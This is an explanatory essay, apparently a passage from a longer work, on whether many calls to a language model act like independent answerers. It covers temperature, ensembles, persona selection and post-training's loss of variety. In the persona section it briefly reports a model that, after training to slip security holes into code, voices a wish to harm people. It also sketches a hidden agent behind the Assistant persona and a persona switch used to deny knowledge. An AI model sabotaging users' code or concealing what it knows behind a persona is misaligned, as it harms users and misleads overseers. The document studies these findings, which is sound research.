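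Lowering the temperature changes this by favouring whatever was already most likely. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 40% of chess players would find the best move in some position, and the rest would divide equally among four worse moves. The middle column of the table shows how often a model of these players would choose the best move. The last column shows this for a position where only 30% of players would find the best move, 40% would make the same tempting mistake, and 15% would choose each of two other moves.

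| Temperature | Best move, when it is the most common choice | Best move, when a mistake is more common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 23% |
| Near 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always makes the move that the largest number of players would make. A single call therefore gives the result of a vote among all the players, which is wrong when the most popular move is a mistake.

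Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters (learned numbers), on human games from the website Lichess. The models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, are named after the highest player rating allowed in their training games (they are unrelated to the 2026 *Chessformer*). The training data were written records of moves and results, without players' ratings, a board or the rules. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to three strengths.

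At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised ChessFormer 1000's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players usually playing sensibly but blundering in different positions from one another.

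ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in its training games than in the 1300 set, and less in the 1300 set than in the 1000 set. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, whereas a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than error rate. Stronger players presumably lose more games because they all lack certain ideas, which a vote among them can't supply.

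That explanation is plausible but not established. The two successful models both stopped at about 1500, which may be near the limit for a network of that size playing without a board. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a later transformer, also trained only on moves, that beat the *Transcendence* model in a match. Training on moves can therefore lead to stronger play, but the match doesn't show whether the data or the network limited ChessFormer 1500.

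The chess results may also come partly from filtering out each player's random mistakes, not just from combining many players. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature can beat even a single expert whose mistakes are random. If Hugh knows every answer but slips at random on 30% of questions, a model trained on Hugh alone and run at a low temperature will outperform him. Describing a 1000-rated player as a noisy 1500-rated one relies on the same effect. The experiment did not separate one player's slips from differences between players, so we can't use it to work out how many people the model was equivalent to.

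### Three ways to outperform every author

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this cancelling of mistakes *skill denoising* and add two other ways a model can surpass the people who wrote its training data. They built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, generated simulated experts who each believed some true claims and some false ones, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

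In the denoising experiment, the experts' errors were random and unrelated. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. Such a large gain was possible because experts who were right about a fact all gave the same answer, while the errors were scattered over many wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

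Real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, so a vote may only confirm them. *Skill selection* avoids this problem when experts write more about what they know, because the mixture's weights then depend on the question. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer has the opposite record. If half the questions are medical and half are legal, each expert is right 60% of the time, and so is a mixture that always weights them equally. But if doctors write 90% of the text about medicine and lawyers write 90% of the text about law, the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84% of the time. It is then more accurate than either expert at a temperature of 1, without any vote. The result in *Transcendence* does not rule this out, because it assumes equal weights on every question.

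In the selection experiment, each simulated expert had only 1% or 10% of the facts right, concentrated in certain areas. The model reached almost perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about the areas they knew. Accuracy fell when they wrote more about subjects they did not know. This is a concern for real training data, because many people who are not doctors write confidently about medicine.

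*Skill generalization* means answering a question that no single author could. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, while nobody knows both. When the model had to name the birthplace of the book's author directly, it got 34% of questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the training sentences in different ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues note that naming the intermediate step turns the task back into skill selection, because some expert knows each part.

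HCH does the same when it splits a question. One call in the tree can answer who wrote the book, and another can answer where that person was born. In each call, the model draws on whichever authors wrote about that fact, so the subquestions don't need to go to different specialists. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and stock sentences stating invented facts, and larger models may need less help to combine what they have learned.

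### What is left for a team of calls

Lowering the temperature gives a single call the benefit of a vote among many. In the first chess position, one call at a temperature of 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, and a vote among many such calls finds it almost always. One call at a temperature near zero finds it without a vote. Voting among many calls near zero adds nothing, because they all make the same move. The gain from voting therefore shrinks as the temperature falls.

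How quickly it shrinks is unclear. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that base models' answers were 11% less varied in meaning at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, whereas post-training reduced that variety by 62%. The 11% probably understates the effect of temperature, because the cooler runs also used a looser cutoff for unlikely words, which adds variety. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra votes help little once the branching factor is low, but they base this on an experiment that measured how steady the voting scores were, not how much accuracy each extra vote added.

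The two kinds of vote can also give different results for long answers. A low temperature selects the most popular next piece of text, while a vote among calls counts complete conclusions. Suppose that 60% of authors favour an operation, but 20% begin with "Yes", 20% with "Certainly" and 20% with "Surgery". The other 40% all begin with "No". A model at a temperature near zero will start with "No" and continue with a case against the operation, whereas a vote among separate calls at a temperature of 1 will favour it. One call at a low temperature is therefore a poor substitute for a vote among many calls when the answer is an argument of several pages. This matters much less for chess moves, which take only a few characters.

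Separate calls also show how divided the authors are. If calls about the knee split evenly, the parent can tell that surgeons disagree, whereas a hundred low-temperature calls would all return the same confident answer.

The homogeneity objection was partly about expertise, and training on many authors addresses that part fairly well. Every copy of the model has learned from doctors, lawyers and chemists, so a tree of its copies has a wider range of expertise than a hospital staffed by a hundred Hughs. But the first copy already has this knowledge, so the hundredth provides labour and another draw from the same mixture without adding a new field.

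The point about shared error still holds, because low temperature and voting both select a mistake that most writers on a subject make. For example, a model trained on the casino visitors' guesses from 2015 would reproduce that crowd's overestimate.

The team can still use less common knowledge if it does more than vote. Hugh's copies would never ask whether to count in grams or moles, but suppose that 5% of the people who write about dissolving salt and sugar would. A call at a temperature near zero will never produce the question, and a majority vote will discard it. With a hundred fresh calls at a temperature of 1, however, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will produce it, and a parent that reads all hundred replies can act on it.

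## Simulator and persona views, and what post-training does to variety

Most systems that call a model many times use a post-trained assistant rather than a base model. If the assistant answers as the same character every time, a hundred calls will be much less varied than a hundred draws from a mixture of authors. How much less depends partly on how a model relates to the characters it produces, which researchers disagree about.

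### The engine and its characters

The simulator view spread among AI safety researchers in 2022, when the leading examples were base models such as GPT-3. On this view, a base model is a rule for continuing text. If the text describes a smuggler planning a route, the continuation will contain a smuggler with goals, beliefs and a plan. If the scene changes, other characters replace the smuggler, but the rule stays the same. The view therefore distinguishes the rule, which is stored in the model's weights, from the characters, which exist only in the text it produces.

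Supporters of the simulator view compare the model to the laws of physics. Every student in an exam hall obeys the same laws, yet some pass and others fail, and we attribute a failure to the student rather than to physics. Similarly, a model with the same weights may continue one text with a wrong answer and another with the right one.

The simulator view offers a reply to the homogeneity objection. Copies of Hugh share a mind because they share a brain and a past. On this view, two calls to a model share weights roughly as two people share the laws of physics, so they need not share a mind. One call might produce a surgeon who favours operating and another a surgeon who doesn't.

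The comparison with physics fails for knowledge, because a model's weights limit what its characters can know. The laws of physics contain no medical information, so they don't limit a doctor's knowledge in this way. If the weights contain nothing true about a rare disease, no character will know about it, even if the prompt describes an eminent specialist. A character can also know less than the weights could supply, because pre-training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. For example, the most likely reply to a confused forum post may also be confused. A builder can correct this kind of mistake by prompting for a better-informed character, but a gap in the weights affects every call to the model.

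### One character selected from many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied this thinking to assistants. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. On their account, pre-training teaches a model many personas, including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Post-training then acts as evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each approved reply makes the versions of the Assistant who would have given it more likely and the other versions less likely. The two sentences in the surgeons' prompt worked the same way, except that post-training changes the model's weights, so its effect applies to every later call.

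Post-training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues expect both chance and the details of a conversation to affect which version replies, and they do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent person. Their account implies that post-training reduces variety, but does not specify by how much.

Some of the best evidence for the persona view comes from the side effects of narrow training. Researchers trained a model to put security holes in code that users had asked for in good faith, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. This difference makes sense if the training examples are evidence about a character, since someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request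 is following instructions. It would be hard to explain if training taught only a coding habit. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s.

Studies of the networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. One pattern of activity that controls the malicious behaviour also appears when a model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Another pattern, which indicates assistant-like behaviour, is already present in base models. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may detect reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would exaggerate the support for their view.

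### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether complete knowledge of the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals would be enough to predict everything an AI assistant does. It nearly would be in the "operating system" view, where the network is neutral, like a computer running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. In the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network is an alien agent with its own goals, and the Assistant is a mask it could take off.

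An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona replies. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to switch from Alice, a persona whose knowledge runs to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who can therefore deny knowing sincerely. A parent call in an amplification tree could then put the question to a hundred other calls and get a sincere denial from each, because Alice would never be asked.

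Marks and colleagues are uncertain which view is right. Their arguments for the operating system view are that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and that reusing a character is the easiest way for training to produce the desired replies. They expect the first argument to weaken as developers do more post-training.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to teams of calls. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, such as a probability puzzle, and one it strongly prefers to avoid, such as planning to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. With those two tasks, the model wrote "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The post-trained model favoured the preferred task across many variants,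 while its base model gave each outcome about half the probability.

Both views are consistent with this. The alien agent may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or those preferences may have spread to everything the simulation produces. Either way, they affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, so a builder who asks for a different character may still get some of the Assistant's leanings.

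### What each view implies for a team of calls

| View | Default calls | Calls given different personas | Gaps in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator view of a base model | Characters vary unless the prompt picks one out | Errors can differ as much as the characters do | Shared by every call |
| Persona selection with a neutral operating system | A narrow range of Assistants, with many errors in common | Errors can differ, but some Assistant traits may carry over | Shared by every call |
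| Persona selection with a masked shoggoth | One agent behind every reply, with many errors in common | Style changes more than judgement | Shared by every call, as are the agent's aims |

The views disagree most about the third column, and only tests of persona prompts can settle that disagreement. They agree about the last column. Some models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the engine, which they compare to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C and so gives even a brilliant chemist in the novel the wrong boiling point.

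None of this settles whether errors are independent, because different characters can make the same mistakes and one character can make different mistakes on different occasions. To see what is missing, split the variance of a call's error across questions into three parts. E comes from the engine and affects every persona, P comes from the persona, and B is call noise. If every call uses the same persona, the error correlation is

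ρ = (E + P)/(E + P + B).

If each call uses a different persona, and the personas' own errors are unrelated, it is

ρ = E/(E + P + B).

Suppose two models both have B = 20, but the first has E = 60 and P = 20, while the second has E = 10 and P = 70. Default calls to either model have a correlation of 0.8, so any number of them is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent answerers. Varying the personas raises that limit to 1.7 for the first model and 10 for the second. Since both models can also produce many different characters, only a record of their errors under different personas would distinguish them.

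### How alike default calls are

The prediction for default calls is easier to test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 that clearly allow many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They sampled 50 replies per request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which means each token was drawn only from the likeliest tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

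The study converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored pairs of replies for similarity. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered one request 50 times, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. A sampling method designed to increase variety, run at a temperature of 2.0, still left 61% of pairs above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.82. The 1,250 metaphors about time from the 25 models fell into two main groups, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

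We would expect this if every call reached much the same Assistant. However, Jiang and colleagues did not collect 50 people's replies to the same requests, so we can't tell from the scores how much less varied the models' replies are than a crowd's. A high score also doesn't guarantee agreement, since two replies about the same knee injury may use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions. Above all, the study measured similarity, not accuracy. A metaphor for time has no right answer, and fifty calls that all compare time to a river could still make unrelated mistakes when estimating the weight of an ox.

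### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version gives a better idea of what post-training changes. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked both versions of Qwen3-14B questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and repeated each question ten times. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained one. The effect was much weaker in other post-trained models, where the figure ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%. Liu grouped answers by the word pairs they shared, so some of the base model's variety may be only in wording. In a larger test of a post-trained model, answers fell into a single group on 40% of questions when Liu compared word pairs and 79% when Liu compared meanings.

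Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models an explicit target, such as answering A in 70% of calls and B in 30%. They measured the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. In three model families, the average was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their post-trained versions. The mismatch in the OLMo-2 family grew at every stage of post-training:

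| Stage | Mismatch with the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example replies | 0.32 |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.44 |

A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pre-training, mainly on code, matched its targets slightly better than the original base model, so the cause seems to be training to follow instructions rather than extra training in general. Still, producing random answers on request is an unusual skill, and a person might be bad at it too.

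Evidence about errors is more useful for counting judges. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many. They also tested three models without the chat layout in the prompt. About half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. The exact multiples are unstable, since Qwen3-8B's was 35 in one comparison and 10 in another.

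When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to these questions, the post-trained models repeated the same invented answer in 68% of cases. This rate doesn't apply to the models' wrong answers in general, because the researchers had picked out errors with very high probability, which a model is bound to repeat. Such errors made up only about 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' wrong answers.

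They also looked beyond the worst cases and tested whether a model's repeated samples agreed more when it was right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, picking the one with more agreement gave the right answer 78% of the time with base models and 51% with post-trained models, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement among calls to the post-trained models was therefore almost useless as a sign of truth, as the homogeneity objection predicts. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the largest had 14 billion, so the result may differ for the much larger models now in use.

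Post-training also makes a model worse at predicting people, which is what Christiano originally meant the algorithm P to do in HCHᴾ. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, but it grew over successive generations of Qwen models.

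### Whether post-training creates the narrowing or reveals it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that base models already contain the narrow preferences that appear in assistants. They had three base models complete a sentence beginning "time is", varying the text before it but leaving the weights unchanged. With a plain introduction, Llama 3.1's comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its completions described time as a river. With the same words in front, 85% of OLMo 3's completions described time as a thief.

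The persona selection model explains part of this, because a phrase typical of an assistant should make the Assistant the most likely author. But three familiar metaphors, such as "Love is a battlefield", also narrowed the completions without any sign of an assistant. A conventional context seems to produce conventional answers whoever is supposed to be speaking.

Fortier and colleagues then tried to teach a base model new preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including one in which time is a sandwich. The resulting assistant still preferred the river when asked for a metaphor about time. An example that used an image the model already favoured made that image much more common, but the model adopted the sandwich only after five to seven repetitions. They conclude that light post-training can amplify an existing preference but hardly ever introduces one.

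The experiments covered metaphors on five topics, and commercial post-training uses far more examples than they did. Recent pre-training text includes a lot of writing by and about chatbots, so a new base model may have learned its conventional answers from older assistants. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this happened with Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training reduces variety most. Liu blames preference training, while Fortier and colleagues found strong convergence as soon as a model had trained on example replies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* helps reconcile these findings by following two versions of Olmo 3 through the same stages with different data. The Think version, which learned from the worked reasoning of only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety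 in meaning at the example stage and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct version, which learned from a broader set of sources, lost 38% at the example stage and another 23% during preference training. Both ended with a little over a third of the original variety.

### What brings variety back

Raising the temperature does little to increase variety. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's top answer was more than a million times as likely as its second. Reducing those odds to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the software allows at most 2. In Liu's tests, the answers all fell into a single group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5.

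Asking for the whole range of answers in one call works much better than sampling answers one at a time. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o state the probabilities instead of sampling from them, its mismatch with the targets fell from 0.52 to 0.03. In their comparison of its answers with American opinion surveys, polling 100 simulated respondents gave a mismatch of 0.46, while a single request for the public's distribution of answers gave 0.22. A related method, Verbalized Sampling, recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety, according to Liu.

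So a post-trained model can still describe a range of views that no longer appears across its separate calls. A parent can check whether anyone would measure solubility in moles by requesting a list of approaches. It should not count the items as votes, because they all come from one call's account of what people think, and any mistake in that account affects every item.

Jang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and reworded the question between calls, which reduced the mismatch with the surveys by 21%. Part of that gain comes from the model's sensitivity to details that should not matter. For a factual question, these changes could simply add call noise, which raises the effective number without making the team more accurate.

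Changes to training can preserve more variety, but some greatly reduce accuracy. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which went straight to reinforcement learning without the example and preference stages, kept 93% of the base model's variety. They solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 93% for the Think version. Huang and colleagues instead limited how far preference training could push apart the probabilities of preferred and rejected replies. In one model with 7 billion parameters, this produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard preference training and left general reasoning scores intact. Few builders can retrain a model, but they can compare available ones, and Liu's results suggest that models of similar size differ widely.

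### Choosing between a base model and an assistant

For most nodes in a tree, the assistant is the better choice, because its advantage in accuracy is larger than the gain the base model can get from voting. On GSM8K, Olmo 3's base model was right 56% of the time with one call and about 80% of the time with a vote over 16 calls, which removed more than half of its errors. The assistant version, Think, was right 93% of the time with one call, and voting added 0.4 points, removing about 6% of its errors.

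The assistant gained little partly because it had so few errors left to remove. A fairer comparison uses two post-trained versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero version and 7 points for the Think version with its written reasoning switched off. The study attributes the difference to variety, since the RL-Zero version's correct solutions were twice as varied. But a vote on final answers depends more on whether the wrong answers differ from one another, and the study did not isolate that effect. Still, the result suggests that losing variety reduces the gain from voting when accuracy is equal.

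The base model's variety does not protect against popular mistakes. On TruthfulQA, voting made every version of Olmo 3, including the base model, less accurate than a single call. This is expected when most authors share the misconception.

With a reliable checker, the choice between base and post-trained models is closer. Every version of Olmo 3 solved 94% to 97% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts each, so the base model's lower accuracy per call hardly mattered. Base models may also be better at recalling obscure facts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the post-trained versions scored 8 to 11 percentage points lower.

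The trade-off is starker in open-ended work. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B's base model gave about three times as many distinct replies as its post-trained version, whose replies scored about six times higher for quality. It proposes using the two models together. A tree could do this by having the base model suggest considerations and the assistant judge them. The builder would have to keep the base model's prompt plain, since the examples and polite phrases that make its output usable can also remove the variety. Some base models also haven't been released, including the larger ones from the latest generations of Qwen.

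A base model might also help flag doubtful answers. The assistant would answer each question, and the parent would look for outside evidence when the base model's answers to that question varied. Huang and colleagues' 78% figure makes this worth trying, but it measures how well agreement among a base model's answers identifies that model's own correct answers. A builder would need to check, on questions with known answers, that disagreement also predicts when the assistant is wrong.

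## Asking the same model again, compared with asking a different model

A builder with a budget of thirty calls can ask one model the same question thirty times or spread the calls over several models. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested both on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference.

### Thirty calls to one model

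The main experiment used 529 questions and 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, so the study measured errors in powers of ten and capped them at five. Each model typically answered each question about 350 times, in teams of 2 to 30 whose members received the same prompt and did not see each other's answers, for a total of 2.51 million answers.

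Depending on the model, single calls came within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions and missed by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%. Averaging thirty calls to the same model cut the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. It would have cut the error by 74% to 79% if each model's errors had fallen above and below the truth at random on every question.

The calls did not influence one another. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between teammates. But that average error made up most of the total error. Across questions, the errors of two calls to the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty calls equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. In a typical model, the shared error varied between questions by about 2.6 powers of ten, or a factor of 400. Given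 the correlation of 0.906, this implies that the noise between calls to the same model was only about a factor of 7.

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at around two million. This pattern explains only about 17% of the variation in the error the models share. Mistakes in the answer key also explain little of the shared error, since removing the 29 suspicious questions changed it by about 5%.

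Raising the temperature did not help much. In four models, going from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers about four times as spread out, but the average of ten calls stayed nearly the same, and its error changed by about 1% at most.

Using a set of solved questions to correct the estimates helped slightly more. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to nine tenths of the questions and applied it to the rest. Teams of thirty then had a median of 4.3% less error than one uncorrected call, compared with 1.5% without the correction. The correction removed the model's overall bias but not its errors on particular questions, because a correction that depends only on the estimate adjusts a mistaken high estimate in the same way as a correct one.

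Skipping one of the 28 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model reduced the shared error, lowering the model's team error by about 11%. Every call used the same edited model, so the gain came from changing the model rather than making the calls differ from one another. The test covered only one model and 150 questions, so the result may not generalize.

### Mixing the models

Fortuna and Bertalanič also formed 4,928 five-member teams, each mixing two to five models. A typical mixed team had 6.3% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of its models. That was about four times the gain from asking one model five times instead of once. Mixing the five models with the most similar accuracy gave a gain of 6.6%.

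No mixture was significantly better than five calls to the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among mixtures of five models, the members' average accuracy predicted the mixture's error almost perfectly, and their average error correlation had almost no predictive value. A builder who knows which model is best for a task should usually start with it. Mixing is more useful when several models are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best.

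### How many different models one model is worth

Calls to different models had an error correlation of 0.591. The casino study by van Dolder and van den Assem asked how many different people one person's repeated guesses are worth. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not make this comparison for models, but their two correlations are enough for a rough calculation. If the variance of one call's error is set to 1, it divides into three parts:

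- 0.591 is error that the models have in common.
- 0.906 − 0.591 = 0.315 is shared error peculiar to one model.
- 1 − 0.906 = 0.094 is call noise.

In the human formula, the error peculiar to one model takes the place of personal bias, and call noise takes the place of a person's noise:

T\*∞ = 1 + 0.094/0.315 ≈ 1.3.

Unlimited calls to one model therefore reduce variance about as much as one call to each of 1.3 different models. They leave a variance of 0.906, whereas one call to each of two models leaves about 0.80. The casino figure for one person was about 1.4 to 1.6, so by this measure asking a model many times is much like asking a person many times, though the model is perhaps a little more repetitive.

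The earlier figure of 1.10 is lower than 1.3 because it is measured in answerers who share no variation in error across questions, while 1.3 is measured in different models, which share more than half of that variation. Even an unlimited number of different models would be worth only 1/0.591, or about 1.7, fully independent answerers.

The calculation is rough because it assumes that every model's errors have the same variance and uses averages over models that differ widely. The correlation between calls was 0.986 for llama3.3-70b and 0.805 for marin-8b. If both had a correlation of 0.591 with other models, the result would be 1.04 for llama3.3-70b and 1.9 for marin-8b. The calculation also covers only small models doing one kind of task without extended reasoning.

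The calculation also implies that a team of five different models should have a typical error about 15% lower than five calls to one of them, but the study measured a gain of 6.6%. The study scored average absolute error rather than squared error, and the correlations leave out each model's overall bias, both of which could contribute to the gap.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar result with larger models. Chen chose six models of similar accuracy from a pool that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation was 0.80 between repeated calls to the best single model and 0.42 between different models. The same calculation gives 1.5, but the formula is only a rough guide to voting when answers are scored as right or wrong, as Chen's were.

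| Test | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models | Unlimited calls to one model are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi problems, main run | 0.906 | 0.591 | 1.3 models |
| Fermi problems, second run | 0.913 | 0.601 | 1.3 models |
| Science Olympiad estimates | 0.887 | 0.557 | 1.3 models |
| Counting objects in containers | 0.733 | 0.368 | 1.7 models |
| Chen's models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.5 models |

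The first four rows come from Fortuna and Bertalanič. The container questions most resemble the casino's competition, but there were only 15, so the 1.7 is imprecise.

Chen also found that three calls to different models of similar accuracy beat three calls to the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across all 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On a set of mathematics problems where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

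### Why a committee of models falls short

Different models are still far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, adding similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of equally accurate judges who voted independently. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

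Unanimous votes were also much less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on these tasks. The comparison favours people because the answer most people gave counted as correct, even if it was a shared mistake.

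Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between them only slightly. Models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

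A test of legal knowledge shows the same gap between what a group of models can answer and what it answers by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, less than the 90.5% that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got right alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

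Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true only compared with the best model. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote gained almost ten points over a model picked at random. The vote fell short of the best model partly because the group included several weak ones, two of which scored below 60%. Chen found a similar loss when mixing models of unequal quality. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

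The 98.4% probably also overstates what the models know. With four options and 15 models, some right answers will be lucky guesses. Chen tested this on 130 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how often every model in a group will fail on the same problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Calculations based on pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2%. The gap is probably because almost every model fails on the same few problems, which has little effect on the average correlation between pairs. A builder who needs at least one right answer should therefore use questions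 with known answers to measure how often all the models fail on the same question.

Even when one of the models is right, a person or program still has to identify which one. Chen trained several programs to predict which model to use based on a question's wording. The best program achieved about 9% of the gain that perfect choices would have produced, which was not distinguishable from zero. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model and asked it to choose, it picked the strongest overall model every time.

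### Choosing models that make different mistakes

Lower correlation is worth less than builders might expect when one model checks another. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will then both accept a false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 8.2%. Replacing one instead with a model that accepts only 10% of false claims, while leaving the correlation at 0.36, reduces the rate to 6.3%.

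Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

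Comparing models' replies may be a better way to choose partners than going by model family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how much space a file-compression program saves when it stores two models' replies together. Larger savings, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters, mean the replies share more patterns.

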